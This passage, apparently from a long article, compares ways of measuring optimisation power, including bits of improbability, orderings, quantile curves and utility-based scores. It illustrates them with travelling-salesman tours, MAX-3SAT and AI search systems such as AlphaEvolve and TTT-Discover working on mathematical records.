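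Suppose the worst possible solution has utility 0, the human one 80, the AI's 81 and the best possible one 100. The AI's gain over the human is then 1% of the range. In practical terms, someone with these utilities would accept at most a 1-in-81 risk of ending up with the worst solution to replace the human solution with the AI's. But the range depends on extremes that may never occur. If we add a possible catastrophe with utility −1,000,000, the AI's gain shrinks to about a millionth of the range, even if the catastrophe has practically no chance of happening.

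Comparing the gain with the spread of values under the default distribution avoids this, because an outcome with a negligible probability usually has little effect on the spread. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. In the example where half of all solutions have at least a 0.99 chance of success, the standard deviation depends on the other half. If the chances are spread evenly between 0.98 and 1, it is about 0.006, so a gain of 0.01 is large. If half the solutions fail outright and the rest are close to 0.99, it is about 0.5, and the same gain is tiny. But like the bits, this comparison mainly shows how unusual a result is, so a gain can be large by this standard and still matter little. When every available solution works at least 98% of the time, most people won't care much which one they get.

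Armstrong compared the AI with humans, so perhaps the most natural way to measure the AI's gain is against what humans had already achieved. If the average default outcome has utility 50, humans gained 30 and the AI added 1 more, about 3% of the human gain. This measure works badly when humans have barely beaten chance. If the default average were 79.9, the AI's gain would be ten times the human gain.

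Utility has no natural zero, so a percentage difference between two utilities is not meaningful. If the human solution has a utility of 80 and the AI's has 81, the AI's utility is 1.25% higher. Subtracting 79 from every utility leaves all choices the same but makes the AI's solution "twice as good" as the human one. Percentages are reasonable for dollars, lengths or lives saved, which have a natural zero.

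None of these yardsticks is right for every purpose. Someone deciding whether to pay for more search needs to compare the gain with the cost. Better delivery routes might cut a company's fuel bill by only 0.1%, but if the bill is $10 billion a year, that saves $10 million a year. A gain may also be tiny under one objective and decisive under another. If a machine needs 1,000 independent parts to work at once, and each works with probability 0.99, the machine works about 0.004% of the time. Raising each part's probability to 0.9999 makes the machine work about 90% of the time.

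### Gambles over ranked states

Armstrong showed how a ranking fails for uncertain results by using the system with eight equally likely states. Suppose an optimiser can't be sure of reaching X7, and instead has an equal chance of reaching X7 or X4. These states score 3 bits and 1 bit, so the average is 2 bits, the same as reaching X6 for certain. Armstrong then changed the utilities without changing the order of the states:

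| Utilities of X4, X6 and X7 | Expected utility of the gamble | Utility of X6 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 and 7 | 5.5 | 6 | X6, slightly |
| 4, 6 and ten trillion | About 5 trillion | 6 | The gamble, by far |
| 4, ten trillion minus 1, and ten trillion | About 5 trillion | About 10 trillion | X6, by far |

The average of the bits is 2 in every row, so it can't show which option is better.

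Other ways of scoring the gamble do no better. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky compares the bits to a kind of negative entropy, where entropy measures uncertainty about a system's state. The entropy of a fair coin toss between two distinct states is the average of their entropies plus one bit for the uncertainty about the toss. If optimisation scores worked the same way, the gamble would score 3 bits, as much as reaching X7 for certain, even though the optimiser would reach only X4 half the time.

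Armstrong also tried counting every possible gamble over the eight states as a separate outcome, all equally likely by default. But there are infinitely many gambles, so the default probability of getting X7 for certain is zero, and its score is infinite. If a gamble's score were the average of its parts' scores, even a gamble that almost always gave X0, the worst state, would have an infinite score if it had any chance of X7. A commenter replied that real agents never achieve certainty, and that one should score a gamble by the share of gambles with at least as high an expected utility. This gives sensible scores, but it requires a utility function.

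Altair's early attempt raised a related problem that arises even when the result is certain. Two optimisers can achieve the same utility, with the same share of default outcomes above them, and so score the same number of bits. The second seems less impressive than the first if the outcomes above its result are far better than those above the first's, because it missed much more. It seems more impressive if the outcomes below its result are far worse, because it avoided them.

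In the eight-state system, an optimiser that reaches X6 scores 2 bits and gets a utility of 6, while a random draw averages 3.5. If X7 is worth 7,000 instead of 7, reaching X6 still scores 2 bits, but a random draw averages about 878. Someone with these utilities would rather take the random draw than have X6 for certain, so a positive number of bits doesn't guarantee that an optimiser did better than chance in expected utility. If X7 is worth 7 and X0 is worth −7,000, reaching X6 again scores 2 bits, but it is a great improvement on a random draw, which averages about −872.

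Mateusz Bagiński, who studied the question during a 2024 AI Safety Camp, compared two agents whose outcomes are uncertain. One reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise. The other reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. If the four states have utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the first agent has an expected utility of 5.5 and the second 8.91. If the second-best state has a utility of 2 instead of 9, the first agent still has 5.5, but the second falls to 1.98.

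A ranking is sometimes enough to compare uncertain results. If one agent is at least as likely as another to reach each rank or better, it does at least as well in expectation whatever the utilities are. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance. Neither of Bagiński's agents dominates the other. The first is more likely to reach the best state (50% against 0%), but the second is more likely to reach one of the best two (99% against 50%). An observer who knows only the ranking can report these probabilities but can't say which agent does better in expectation.

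Bagiński considered using the bits as the missing numbers. If the four states are the top four of eight equally likely ones, they score 3, 2, 1.42 and 1 bits. The first agent then averages about 2.21 bits and the second 1.99, so the first ranks higher even when the second-best state is nearly as good as the best and the second agent is clearly preferable. Averaging the bits amounts to choosing a utility function in which the gaps between outcomes depend on how common the outcomes are, not on how much anyone wants them.

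Time causes trouble as well as chance, because a process that runs for years may pass through both high-ranking and low-ranking states. As Bagiński noted, an ordering lets an observer compare two processes at one chosen moment, or by their best, worst or median states, but not by their averages. Altair replied that there is no need to add up value over time, because only the later state matters. If an agent cares that something happened, its memory of the event is part of the later state and can affect the ranking. This works only if the event leaves a trace. Two patients might end up equally healthy with no memory of their treatment, and the final states would then rank equally even if one patient had suffered far more.

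### Altair's case for orderings

Altair accepts that choosing between gambles requires utilities, but says that optimisation, meaning movement up an ordering, does not require such choices. A ball rolling downhill optimises in this sense, though it has no goals. Agents are a narrower class of optimisers because they choose actions whose results are uncertain.

Altair's example has five states, ranked from A (worst) to E (best), and an agent that starts in C. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. The other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the utilities of A to E are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4. Raising E's utility makes the second action better, and lowering A's makes the first one better. The agent can't choose well without knowing the sizes of the gaps between the utilities. Natural selection doesn't involve such a choice,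 since mutations occur at random and some of the organisms that carry them die.

Altair also cites gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a system's settings to reduce its error. Gradient descent is a less clear example, because it normally takes larger steps where the slope is steeper. Replacing the error with its logarithm would preserve the order of the settings but change the steps. We can still tell from the order alone that the error went down.

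In *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, Altair gives two reasons for starting with orderings. Definitions with fewer parts are easier to understand, and theorems that assume less are more likely to apply to real systems. For example, a theorem that holds for any ordering applies to both an investor who maximises dollars and one who maximises log dollars.

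Other researchers doubted that utilities belong only to agents. One suggested that they might describe a ball that comes to rest in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, but recognised that if the ball's usual behaviour defines what it "wants", measuring how well it achieves this is circular. Altair answered that the theory covers deterministic systems, which follow a single path from any starting state, so the question of frequency doesn't arise. Another researcher objected that a system can act without deciding between gambles, for instance by picking one at random. That seems true, but it shows only that some systems can act without utilities, and Altair would probably agree.

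Bagiński replies that most environments of interest are uncertain, at least to the people studying them, so measuring optimisation in practice will require numbers anyway. Altair partly concedes this. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that an ordering shows whether a system is moving upwards, but that comparing how strongly two systems optimise typically requires a probability measure "or even a utility function". Another page of the same wiki, *Optimization*, lists the available measures of strength. With only an ordering, one can ask how far up the ordering a system moved and for how long. Adding a probability measure lets one count bits. The page includes expected utility only for systems in which some identifiable part does the optimising.

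The two sides mostly answer different questions. An ordering and a default distribution are enough to determine whether a known result is an improvement and how unlikely a result at least that good was by chance. Yudkowsky wanted this information in order to recognise an optimiser. It doesn't show whether the improvement was large, whether it was worth the search, or which of two risky plans to choose. A hospital choosing between the two cancer cures needs to know how much worse a failed treatment is than a permanent headache, which it can't learn from either cure's score in bits.

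## How much value extra search buys

The quantile function of value under the default distribution, written Q, gives an exact formula for the value at b bits. For example, Q(0.9) is the value that 90% of default outcomes fall short of and 10% reach or exceed. Since only a fraction 2^-b of default outcomes reach the value at b bits, that value is

v(b) = Q(1 − 2^-b)

In the system with eight equally likely states and utilities from 0 to 7, v(1) is 4, v(2) is 6 and v(3) is 7. The curve ends at 3 bits because no outcome in that system scores higher. An optimiser that goes from b bits to b + k bits gains v(b + k) − v(b). Armstrong complained that this gain can be tiny even when k is ten thousand, but its size depends on the shape of the curve.

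### The best of N random draws

The simplest optimiser draws N outcomes at random from the default distribution and keeps the best. To reach v(b), at least one draw has to land in the top fraction 2^-b. All N draws miss with probability (1 − 2^-b)^N, so the search succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 2^-b)^N

A blind search of 2^b draws has about a 63% chance of finding a solution that scores at least b bits, for all but the smallest b. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 4.6 times as many draws, or a little over two doublings. The median best score from N draws is log₂ N plus about half a bit, so the best of 1,024 draws typically scores about 10.5 bits and the best of a million about 20.5. Each further bit therefore takes twice as many draws.

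We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how many draws a blind search would have made to get a single b-bit result. The best-supported estimate is about 2^b, but one result is weak evidence. For a 20-bit result, the best-supported estimate is about a million draws, yet 40,000 and five million are each only ten times less well supported.

### Four curves

The table gives v(b) for four shapes that the default distribution of value might have.

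| Distribution of value | Value at b bits | 10 bits | 20 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (evenly spread from 0.98 to 1) | 1 − 0.02 × 2^-b | 0.99998 | 0.99999998 | 1 − 1.6 × 10^-32 |
| Normal (standard deviations above the average) | close to 1.18√b for very large b | 3.10 | 4.76 | 11.5 |
| Exponential (multiples of the average) | 0.693b | 6.9 | 13.9 | 69.3 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (multiples of the minimum) | 2^(b/2) | 32 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

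The bounded row is one version of the reader's example from *How to measure optimisation power*, where all the bits after the first add at most 0.01 in total. The normal distribution is the bell curve. In the exponential distribution, the share of outcomes that do better halves every time the value rises by 0.693. In the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a fraction 1/v² of outcomes reach v or more, so outcomes that reach a value 100 times as high are 10,000 times rarer.

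The curves also differ in how much value one more bit adds. The eleventh bit adds 0.00001 on the bounded curve, 0.2 on the normal, 0.69 on the exponential and 13 on the Pareto. The hundred-and-first bit adds almost nothing on the bounded curve, 0.06 on the normal and still 0.69 on the exponential. On the Pareto curve, where every bit multiplies the value by 1.41, it adds more than the first ninety-seven bits combined.

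Suppose each random draw reduces the searcher's net gain by 0.001, in the table's units, and the searcher must decide beforehand how many to make. The searcher should add draws until the next one would raise the average best value by less than 0.001. That means 3 draws on the bounded curve, roughly 300 on the normal, about 1,000 on the exponential and about 785,000 on the Pareto. On the Pareto curve, the average is also a poor guide to a single search. The best of 1,024 draws averages 57, but its median is only 38, because a few searches find very large values.

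Whether ten thousand extra bits make a solution "only a tiny bit better", as in Armstrong's example, depends on how value is distributed. Suppose the human solution scores 100 bits and the AI's scores 10,100. On the normal curve, the human solution is 11.5 standard deviations above the average and the AI's is about 118. On the exponential curve, the AI's solution gains about 6,900 times the average value, and on the Pareto curve it is worth 2^5,000 times as much as the human one. All three gains are large. On the normal curve, the human solution would have to score about 3.5 billion bits before ten thousand more added less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Ten thousand bits add almost nothing when value has a ceiling and the human solution is already close to it. Such ceilings are common, since a probability can't exceed 1 and an engine can't use less than zero fuel, so the example is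 plausible. But it covers only one class of problems, so it doesn't show that extra bits are generally worth little.

Nobody can observe most real curves as far out as 100 bits. A thousand random draws reveal about the first 10 bits, and a trillion reveal about 40. The rest is extrapolation, and a shape that fits well in the middle may fit badly further out. For example, the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin closely follows a normal distribution near its average of 500. At 1,000 bits, the normal curve predicts a result 37 standard deviations above the average. The actual result is 1,000 heads, the maximum possible, which is 31.6 standard deviations above the average.

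### One ranking, many curves

If we apply an increasing function g to every value of the objective, the ranking of outcomes and every bit count stay the same, but the value at b bits changes from v(b) to g(v(b)).

A function of this kind can turn one row of the table into another. If V follows the exponential curve, e^(V/2) follows the Pareto curve and 1 − 0.02e^(−V) follows the bounded one. At 10 bits, for example, V is 6.93, e^(6.93/2) is 32, and 1 − 0.02e^(−6.93) is 0.99998. A more complicated function produces the normal curve. An optimiser that always picks the same outcome can therefore fall on any of the four curves, depending on how the user values that outcome.

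The investor, for example, may care about either dollars or log dollars. If the possible fortunes follow the Pareto curve in dollars, their natural logarithms follow an exponential curve. Going from 10 bits to 20 multiplies the fortune by 32, and so does going from 20 to 30. The second step therefore adds 32 times as many dollars as the first, but both steps add 3.5 log dollars.

The curve also depends on the default distribution. An engineering firm might consider random designs an unfair comparison and use the best of 1,024 random designs as its default. A good design then loses about 10 bits, so the new curve at b bits is roughly the old curve at b + 10. If value follows the exponential curve, 10 bits now correspond to a value of 13.9 instead of 6.9, even though the value of each design is unchanged.

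People who build optimisers sometimes relabel an objective on purpose. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a single problem while it was trying to solve that problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward, which suits a model that has to perform reliably but not one that needs to find a single record-breaking solution. In their example, cutting the running time of a piece of graphics-chip code from 2,000 microseconds to 1,900 might require a breakthrough, yet the two versions would earn nearly the same reward.

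TTT-Discover instead maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β is a positive number. The exponential widens the gaps between high rewards, so the best attempts dominate the average, and more so when β is larger. If R followed the exponential curve in the table, e^(βR) would follow the Pareto curve when β is 1/2. The researchers found that a large β made early training unstable and a small β later gave further improvements too little weight, so they used a method that adjusts β automatically.

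### Ordered performance curves

Engineers have studied the gap between rank and value for decades under the name of ordinal optimisation, a method that Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues developed for choosing among designs that take a lot of resources to evaluate. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, imagine evaluating every possible design exactly and plotting the designs' performance at equal intervals, from best to worst. The resulting graph is the ordered performance curve. In their examples, lower values mean better performance, so the curve starts at its lowest point and never falls.

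The engineers' graph shows the value at b bits on a different scale. A design a fraction x of the way along the axis scores −log₂ x bits, so the top 1% begins at 6.6 bits, and everything beyond 10 bits falls within the first thousandth of the axis.

Lau and Ho distinguish five shapes of performance curve. A problem may have many good designs, many good and many bad ones with few in between, an even mixture of good, middling and bad ones, mostly middling ones, or many bad ones. The designer usually doesn't know the exact curve but can often guess which of the five shapes it has.

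The method looks for a design in, say, the top 5% rather than the best one. Lau and Ho call this goal softening, and it greatly reduces the work required. With 1,000 random draws, the chance of missing the top 5% is 0.95^1,000, or about 5 in 10^23. Finding a design in the top 0.005%, which is 10 more bits of optimisation, would take about a thousand times as many draws for the same confidence.

Goal softening also helps when the designer can only estimate how well a design performs, for instance from a short simulation. The design that looks best is then often not the best, but at least one of the 50 that look best is very likely to be in the true top 50. Even if a designer picks 67 of 1,000 designs at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is among the best 67.

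Whether a top-1% design is any good is another matter. Lau and Ho stress that they mean the top 1% of designs and not the top 1% of performance values, and that in some problems the two are very different. They model the curves with a flexible family of formulas, on a scale where the best design has cost 0 and the worst has cost 1. Two members of the family show how different they can be:

- If the cost at position x is 1 − (1 − x)^(1/8), most designs are good. The last design in the top 1% has a cost of 0.0013, almost as low as the best.
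- If the cost at position x is x^(1/8), most designs are bad. The last design in the top 1% has a cost of 0.56, more than halfway to the worst. Even a one-in-a-million design has a cost of 0.18.

Both top-1% designs score 6.6 bits. The four curves in the earlier table differ in the same way. A top-1% outcome is worth almost as much as a one-in-a-million outcome on the bounded curve, about half as much on the normal, a third as much on the exponential and a hundredth as much on the Pareto.

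Lau and Ho accept this limitation and reply that value was never the aim. They also concede that in a space of 10^10 designs, a design at the edge of the top 1% still has 10^8 designs ahead of it. They recommend ordinal optimisation as a first stage that takes little computation, before the designer examines the surviving candidates by other means. This is sensible, but the second stage can only work with what the first has found. If the curve is steep near the best design, most of the value remains to be gained after the first stage.

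### Tours and clauses

The travelling salesman problem shows how little value the most demanding part of a search may add. The largest road-map example anyone has solved asks for the quickest walk around 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, on 10 December 2024 the researchers sent the table of walking times to Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading program for finding good tours. An hour later he had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, which was later proved to be the shortest possible.

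The first tour was therefore 13,813 seconds, or just under four hours, longer than the best one. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the length of the best tour as just over 178 days, so the improvement shortened the walk by less than 0.1%.

Proving that no shorter tour existed took about three months and the equivalent of 44 years of computing on a single processor core. The program sets a lower bound on the length of every tour and raises it until it reaches the length of the tour already found. When it can't raise the bound directly, it splits the remaining tours into two groups, for example those that use a certain road link and those that don't, and tries again on each. It examined 2,121 groups.

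Those 44 years established that the tour was optimal but did not improve it, since Helsgaun already had it on the second day. They also added no bits, because the improbability measure depends on the tour and not on whether anyone knows it is the best. There are about 2^1,220,000 possible tours, so if only one is optimal, it scores about 1.2 million bits against a random tour. Nobody can count how many tours are within 0.1% of its length, so the difference in bits between Helsgaun's two tours is unknown.

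A much smaller problem shows the same pattern over a longer time. The University of Waterloo's *IDA8197*, the log of a problem with 8,197 points, records a tour of length 22,339 in June 2002, after about ten hours of computing. In February 2003 a different program found one of length 22,338. No one proved that this tour was optimal until April 2017, fourteen years later.

In satisfiability problems, theorists can say exactly how much value is easy to get. MAX-3SAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. If the three variables in each clause are different, a random assignment makes all three parts of a clause false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A program can guarantee at least this share by going through the variables one at a time and giving each the truth value that keeps the expected number of satisfied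 clauses from falling.

In 1997 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any share of satisfied clauses above 7/8, however small the improvement, is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do it quickly on all such formulas. The faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't affect this result, because their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the formula's size.

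Suppose a formula has 100 variables, 1,000 clauses and exactly one assignment that satisfies every clause. That assignment scores 100 bits, while an assignment that satisfies 875 clauses scores at most 7. If p is the share of assignments that satisfy at least 875 clauses, the average number satisfied is at most 874 + 126p, because the other assignments satisfy at most 874 and none satisfies more than 1,000. The average is 875, so p is at least 1/126, which corresponds to a score of at most 7 bits.

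So about seven bits are enough to satisfy at least 875 clauses, and more than ninety further bits can add at most 125. If each clause is a customer's request, the last 125 are worth one seventh of the first 875. But if the formula describes a circuit that works only when every clause holds, satisfying 999 clauses is worth no more than satisfying 875, and all the value comes with the hundredth bit. Håstad's theorem applies equally in both cases, because it concerns how hard it is to satisfy clauses, not how much satisfying them is worth.

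### A record improved by three millionths

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for solutions by having language models write and revise programs, which an automatic checker scores. One record it broke was on a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of n numbers. Subtracting each number in the second set from each number in the first gives a list of differences, and the most frequent difference should occur as few times as possible. With the numbers from 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce no difference more than once.

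The lowest achievable count divided by n approaches a constant as n grows. The constant's exact value is unknown, but a suitable construction can prove an upper bound on it. AlphaEvolve lowered that bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, an improvement of about 0.0008%.

Others have since beaten this record several times. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 in January 2026, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions to open problems and build on one another's work. Agents there reached 0.380871, and a separate system, SimpleTES, then reached 0.380868.

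The list of bounds in *Erdős minimum overlap constant* puts these gains in proportion:

| Year | Upper bound | Source of the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.5 | Erdős |
| 1956 | 0.4 | Motzkin, Ralston and Selfridge |
| 1996 | 0.382002 | Haugland |
| 2016 | 0.380927 | Haugland |
| 2025 | 0.380924 | AlphaEvolve |
| January 2026 | 0.380876 | TTT-Discover |

More than four-fifths of the total improvement since 1955 came within the first year. Improvements since 2016 have lowered the record by only about 0.015%, to SimpleTES's 0.380868. In 2022 the mathematician E. P. White proved that the constant is at least 0.379005, so no construction can improve on the present record by more than about 0.5%. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) narrows down where a better construction could be by dividing the possible constructions into regions and certifying a lower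 bound for each. In twelve of these regions the bound is above 0.3815, so no construction in them can beat the record.

This looks like the bounded curve, on which an optimiser can be far ahead of its rivals in bits but barely ahead in value. Whether the gain is negligible depends on who is judging. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that small numerical improvements matter in such problems because each may rule out a family of approaches. A mathematician who values new kinds of construction might care less about the 0.000048 reduction in the bound than about the asymmetry of TTT-Discover's solution, which AlphaEvolve's lacked.

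Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran a blind search, drawing 25,600 independent attempts from the same language model on each problem and keeping the best. With the model's own attempts as the default distribution, the best of 25,600 scores about 15 bits whatever the problem, but the value of the solution varied. On Erdős's problem, the best attempt gave 0.380906, which beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve's. On a programming contest for graphics chips, the best attempt took 5,390 microseconds on one type of chip, almost four times as long as the best human entry, which took 1,371.

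TTT-Discover made the same number of attempts with the same model and reduced the contest time to 1,161 microseconds. It could do this because it retrained the model after every 512 attempts. Later attempts therefore no longer came from the original distribution, and the search wasn't limited to the roughly 15 bits that blind sampling provides.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared blind sampling with ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Blind sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. On Erdős's problem it reached 0.3811, against 0.3810 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.3809 for AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget. But on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping,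 blind sampling reached 438 spheres in eleven dimensions, while AlphaEvolve reached 593.

The researchers gained more by changing what the methods searched through. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and no further. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to carry out. With the same budget, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. A new formulation replaces the whole curve v(b), rather than only moving further along it as a better search does.

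AlphaEvolve benefited from a change of this kind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that it could not get a bound below 2.6571 on a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences. After the researchers showed it the code for a known mathematical construction, it reached 2.6390.

A small gain doesn't prove that a curve has flattened, because the next method may bring a much larger one. On another problem about sums and differences of sets, where a higher bound is better, AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. According to *Sums and differences of sets* (2025), an explicit construction soon raised it to 1.173050, a larger step than AlphaEvolve's, and the next construction added only 0.000027.

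EinsteinArena's results vary just as widely. By May 2026 its agents had beaten nine records held by AlphaEvolve. They improved the score by 0.00004% on the Tammes problem, which asks how far apart 50 points on a sphere can be, and by 8% on a problem connected with the prime number theorem.

The agents also raised the kissing number in eleven dimensions from 593 to 604, which again shows how much the choice of objective matters. For a long time they had an arrangement of 594 spheres in which some spheres overlapped very slightly. One agent found a better way to reduce the overlap, which cut the penalty for it from about 10^-10 to 10^-50. This 10^40-fold improvement in the penalty had no value when measured by the number of spheres that fit, because the arrangement was still invalid. The agent then noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were close to simple integers and rounded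 them, which removed the overlap completely and made 594 a valid record. The agents reached 600 fairly easily with the same technique, and a wider algebraic search took them to 604.

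## Measures that count utility

Bits don't measure these differences in value, so several researchers have tried to build a measure of optimisation from utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel illustrate the motive in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* with an example of three outcomes. Reaching the second best should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. When the outcomes are equally likely, the improbability measure gives 0.58 bits in both cases, because two of the three are at least as good as the second best.

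### The gain over the default

The simplest measure of this kind subtracts the expected utility (EU) of the default from the expected utility with the optimiser at work:

gain = EU(with the optimiser) − EU(default)

In the system with eight equally likely states and utilities from 0 to 7, a random draw averages 3.5. An optimiser that reaches X6 for certain gains 2.5 over that average, while one with an equal chance of X7 or X4 gains 2, although both have the same average number of bits. The gain always ranks gambles correctly because it is expected utility minus a constant. It is negative when the optimiser does worse than chance.

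The gain in utility still depends on the unit. If we multiply every utility by 10, the preferences stay the same but the gain from reaching X6 becomes 25. To cancel the unit, we have to divide by something that grows by the same factor. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) mention dividing by the difference in utility between any two chosen outcomes. If we choose X7 and X0, reaching X6 scores 2.5/7, or 0.36. This cancels the unit, but someone has to choose the two outcomes, just as someone had to choose the freezing and boiling points of water to define a temperature scale. The authors find the result uninteresting because it is expected utility in another unit.

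A commenter on Altair's early attempt to formalise optimisation power proposed a divisor that nobody has to choose. The baseline there was a random choice among everything the agent could do. The commenter first divided by the average expected utility of these options, saw that this makes no sense if the average is zero or negative, and replaced it with their standard deviation:

score = (EU of the chosen option − average EU of all options) / standard deviation of the options' EUs

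If each of the agent's eight options leads to a different one of the eight states, the standard deviation is 2.29, so X6 scores 1.09 and X7 scores 1.53. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility function does not affect these scores.

This score rises with an option's utility, but only up to a limit set by the option's rarity. An option that makes up a fraction p of all the options can't lie more than √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average, because a very high value also raises the average and the spread. For one option in eight, the limit is √7, or 2.65. X7 nearly reaches it when its utility is 7,000, so raising its utility to a trillion adds almost nothing to the score. For one option in a million, the limit is about 1,000.

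The score also depends on which standard deviation we use. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, which win a prize with probabilities of 51% and 49%. If the prize has utility 1, the buttons' expected utilities are 0.51 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Pressing the better button scores 1, the same as if one button always won and the other never did. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested using the standard deviation of utility over the default outcomes instead. A random press wins half the time in both cases, so this standard deviation is 0.5. The better button then scores 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second, which seems right.

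This version needs a finite standard deviation, as the commenter recognised. The Pareto curve with exponent 2 doesn't have one, so any finite gain on that curve would score zero. For strong optimisers, the commenter offered an alternative that divides the gain by the difference between the highest possible utility and the default average. Reaching X7 then scores 1, and reaching X6 scores 0.71. But if we add to the list an outcome with a utility of 1,000 that nobody could bring about, the score for X6 drops to 0.0025.

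Removing the unit doesn't make scores comparable between agents with different goals. A participant in the same discussion imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. A common scale could rate them equally, since they differ only in their goals, or rate the first higher, since only it succeeds. The participant concluded that only agents with the same utility function can be meaningfully compared. Another was willing to say that the agent with the easy task has more optimisation power, even though the comparison might be unfair.

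### Growth relative to size

Altair's own proposal measured optimisation from moment to moment. Altair wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. The second requirement was that constant positive optimisation should make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimisers naturally improve themselves and so get better and better returns. The candidate that met both was

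OP = (dEU/dt) / |EU|

where dEU/dt is the rate at which expected utility changes and |EU| is its size without the sign. If expected utility is 100 and rises by 5 a day, the score is 0.05 per day. An optimiser that kept up this score would double expected utility about every 14 days. The absolute value is necessary because, without it, a fall from −100 to −105 would count as positive optimisation. Altair disliked it all the same and called it ad hoc.

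The unit of utility cancels out of the formula, and scores from successive periods add up. As long as expected utility stays positive, the total score over a period is the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial expected utility, so two successive doublings score twice as much as one.

But the formula requires a true zero, which a utility function doesn't have. Adding 900 to every utility turns the rise from 100 to 105 into a rise from 1,000 to 1,005, and the score falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Subtracting 99 instead turns it into a rise from 1 to 6, and the score becomes 5. The optimiser has done the same thing each time. If expected utility is exactly zero, the score is infinite.

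Altair looked for a zero point for utility in the conditions that every optimiser needs. An AI needs hardware and energy, and evolution needed certain chemicals, so perhaps an optimiser with no resources has zero utility. On this view, a fall towards zero is especially bad because the optimiser is losing its last chance to achieve anything.

This gives a natural zero for resources, which isn't the same as a zero for utility. A gardener who wants a wood to survive may spend everything on planting it and have no resources left, whether the wood thrives or dies. The two outcomes can't both have zero utility, since the gardener prefers one to the other.

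A commenter also rejected the requirement of exponential growth, arguing that expected utility can grow exponentially only if the optimiser's power grows too. Constant power should therefore produce slower growth, and the plain rate of change would then be good enough. The unit of utility would still be arbitrary, but this is less of a problem than an arbitrary zero because changing the unit preserves the ratio between any two scores.

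### A share of the default utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep the form of the improbability measure and put utilities into it. The original asks what share of the default probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one reached. They ask what share of the default expected utility comes from those outcomes. To remove the arbitrary zero, they measure every utility from the worst outcome:

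OP(x) = −log₂ (A / B)

Here B is the sum of p × (u − u_worst) over all outcomes, where p is an outcome's default probability and u its utility, and A is the same sum over only the outcomes at least as good as x. In the eight-state system, X6 and X7 contribute 6 + 7 = 13 of the total of 28, or 46%, so reaching X6 scores 1.11 bits. Dividing A by B also cancels the unit of utility.

The score is sensitive to the worst outcome, even an imaginary one with no chance of happening. The authors write that adding such an outcome with a hugely negative utility can make the score arbitrarily low, but the score moves the other way. Suppose we add an outcome with utility −1,000 and zero probability. The eight states now lie between 1,000 and 1,007 above the worst outcome, so X6 and X7 contribute 2,013 out of 8,028, or 25.1%, and the score rises to almost exactly 2 bits. As the imaginary outcome gets worse,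 the differences between the real outcomes shrink relative to their distance from it, so the share of utility approaches the share of probability and the score approaches the improbability measure.

A reader suggested measuring utilities from the default instead of the worst outcome, so that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 gets more credit than someone who starts with $1,000,000 and does nothing. According to the reply, this means dividing by zero, because the gains and losses relative to the default average cancel out.

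More seriously, the score falls as the result becomes more valuable. When X7 has a utility of 7, it contributes a quarter of the total, and reaching it scores 2 bits. When its utility is 7,000, it contributes 99.7% of the total, and reaching it scores 0.004 bits. The formula also fails in the three-outcome case that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the best two always contribute all of it. Reaching the second best therefore scores zero, whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst.

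### Utility as description length

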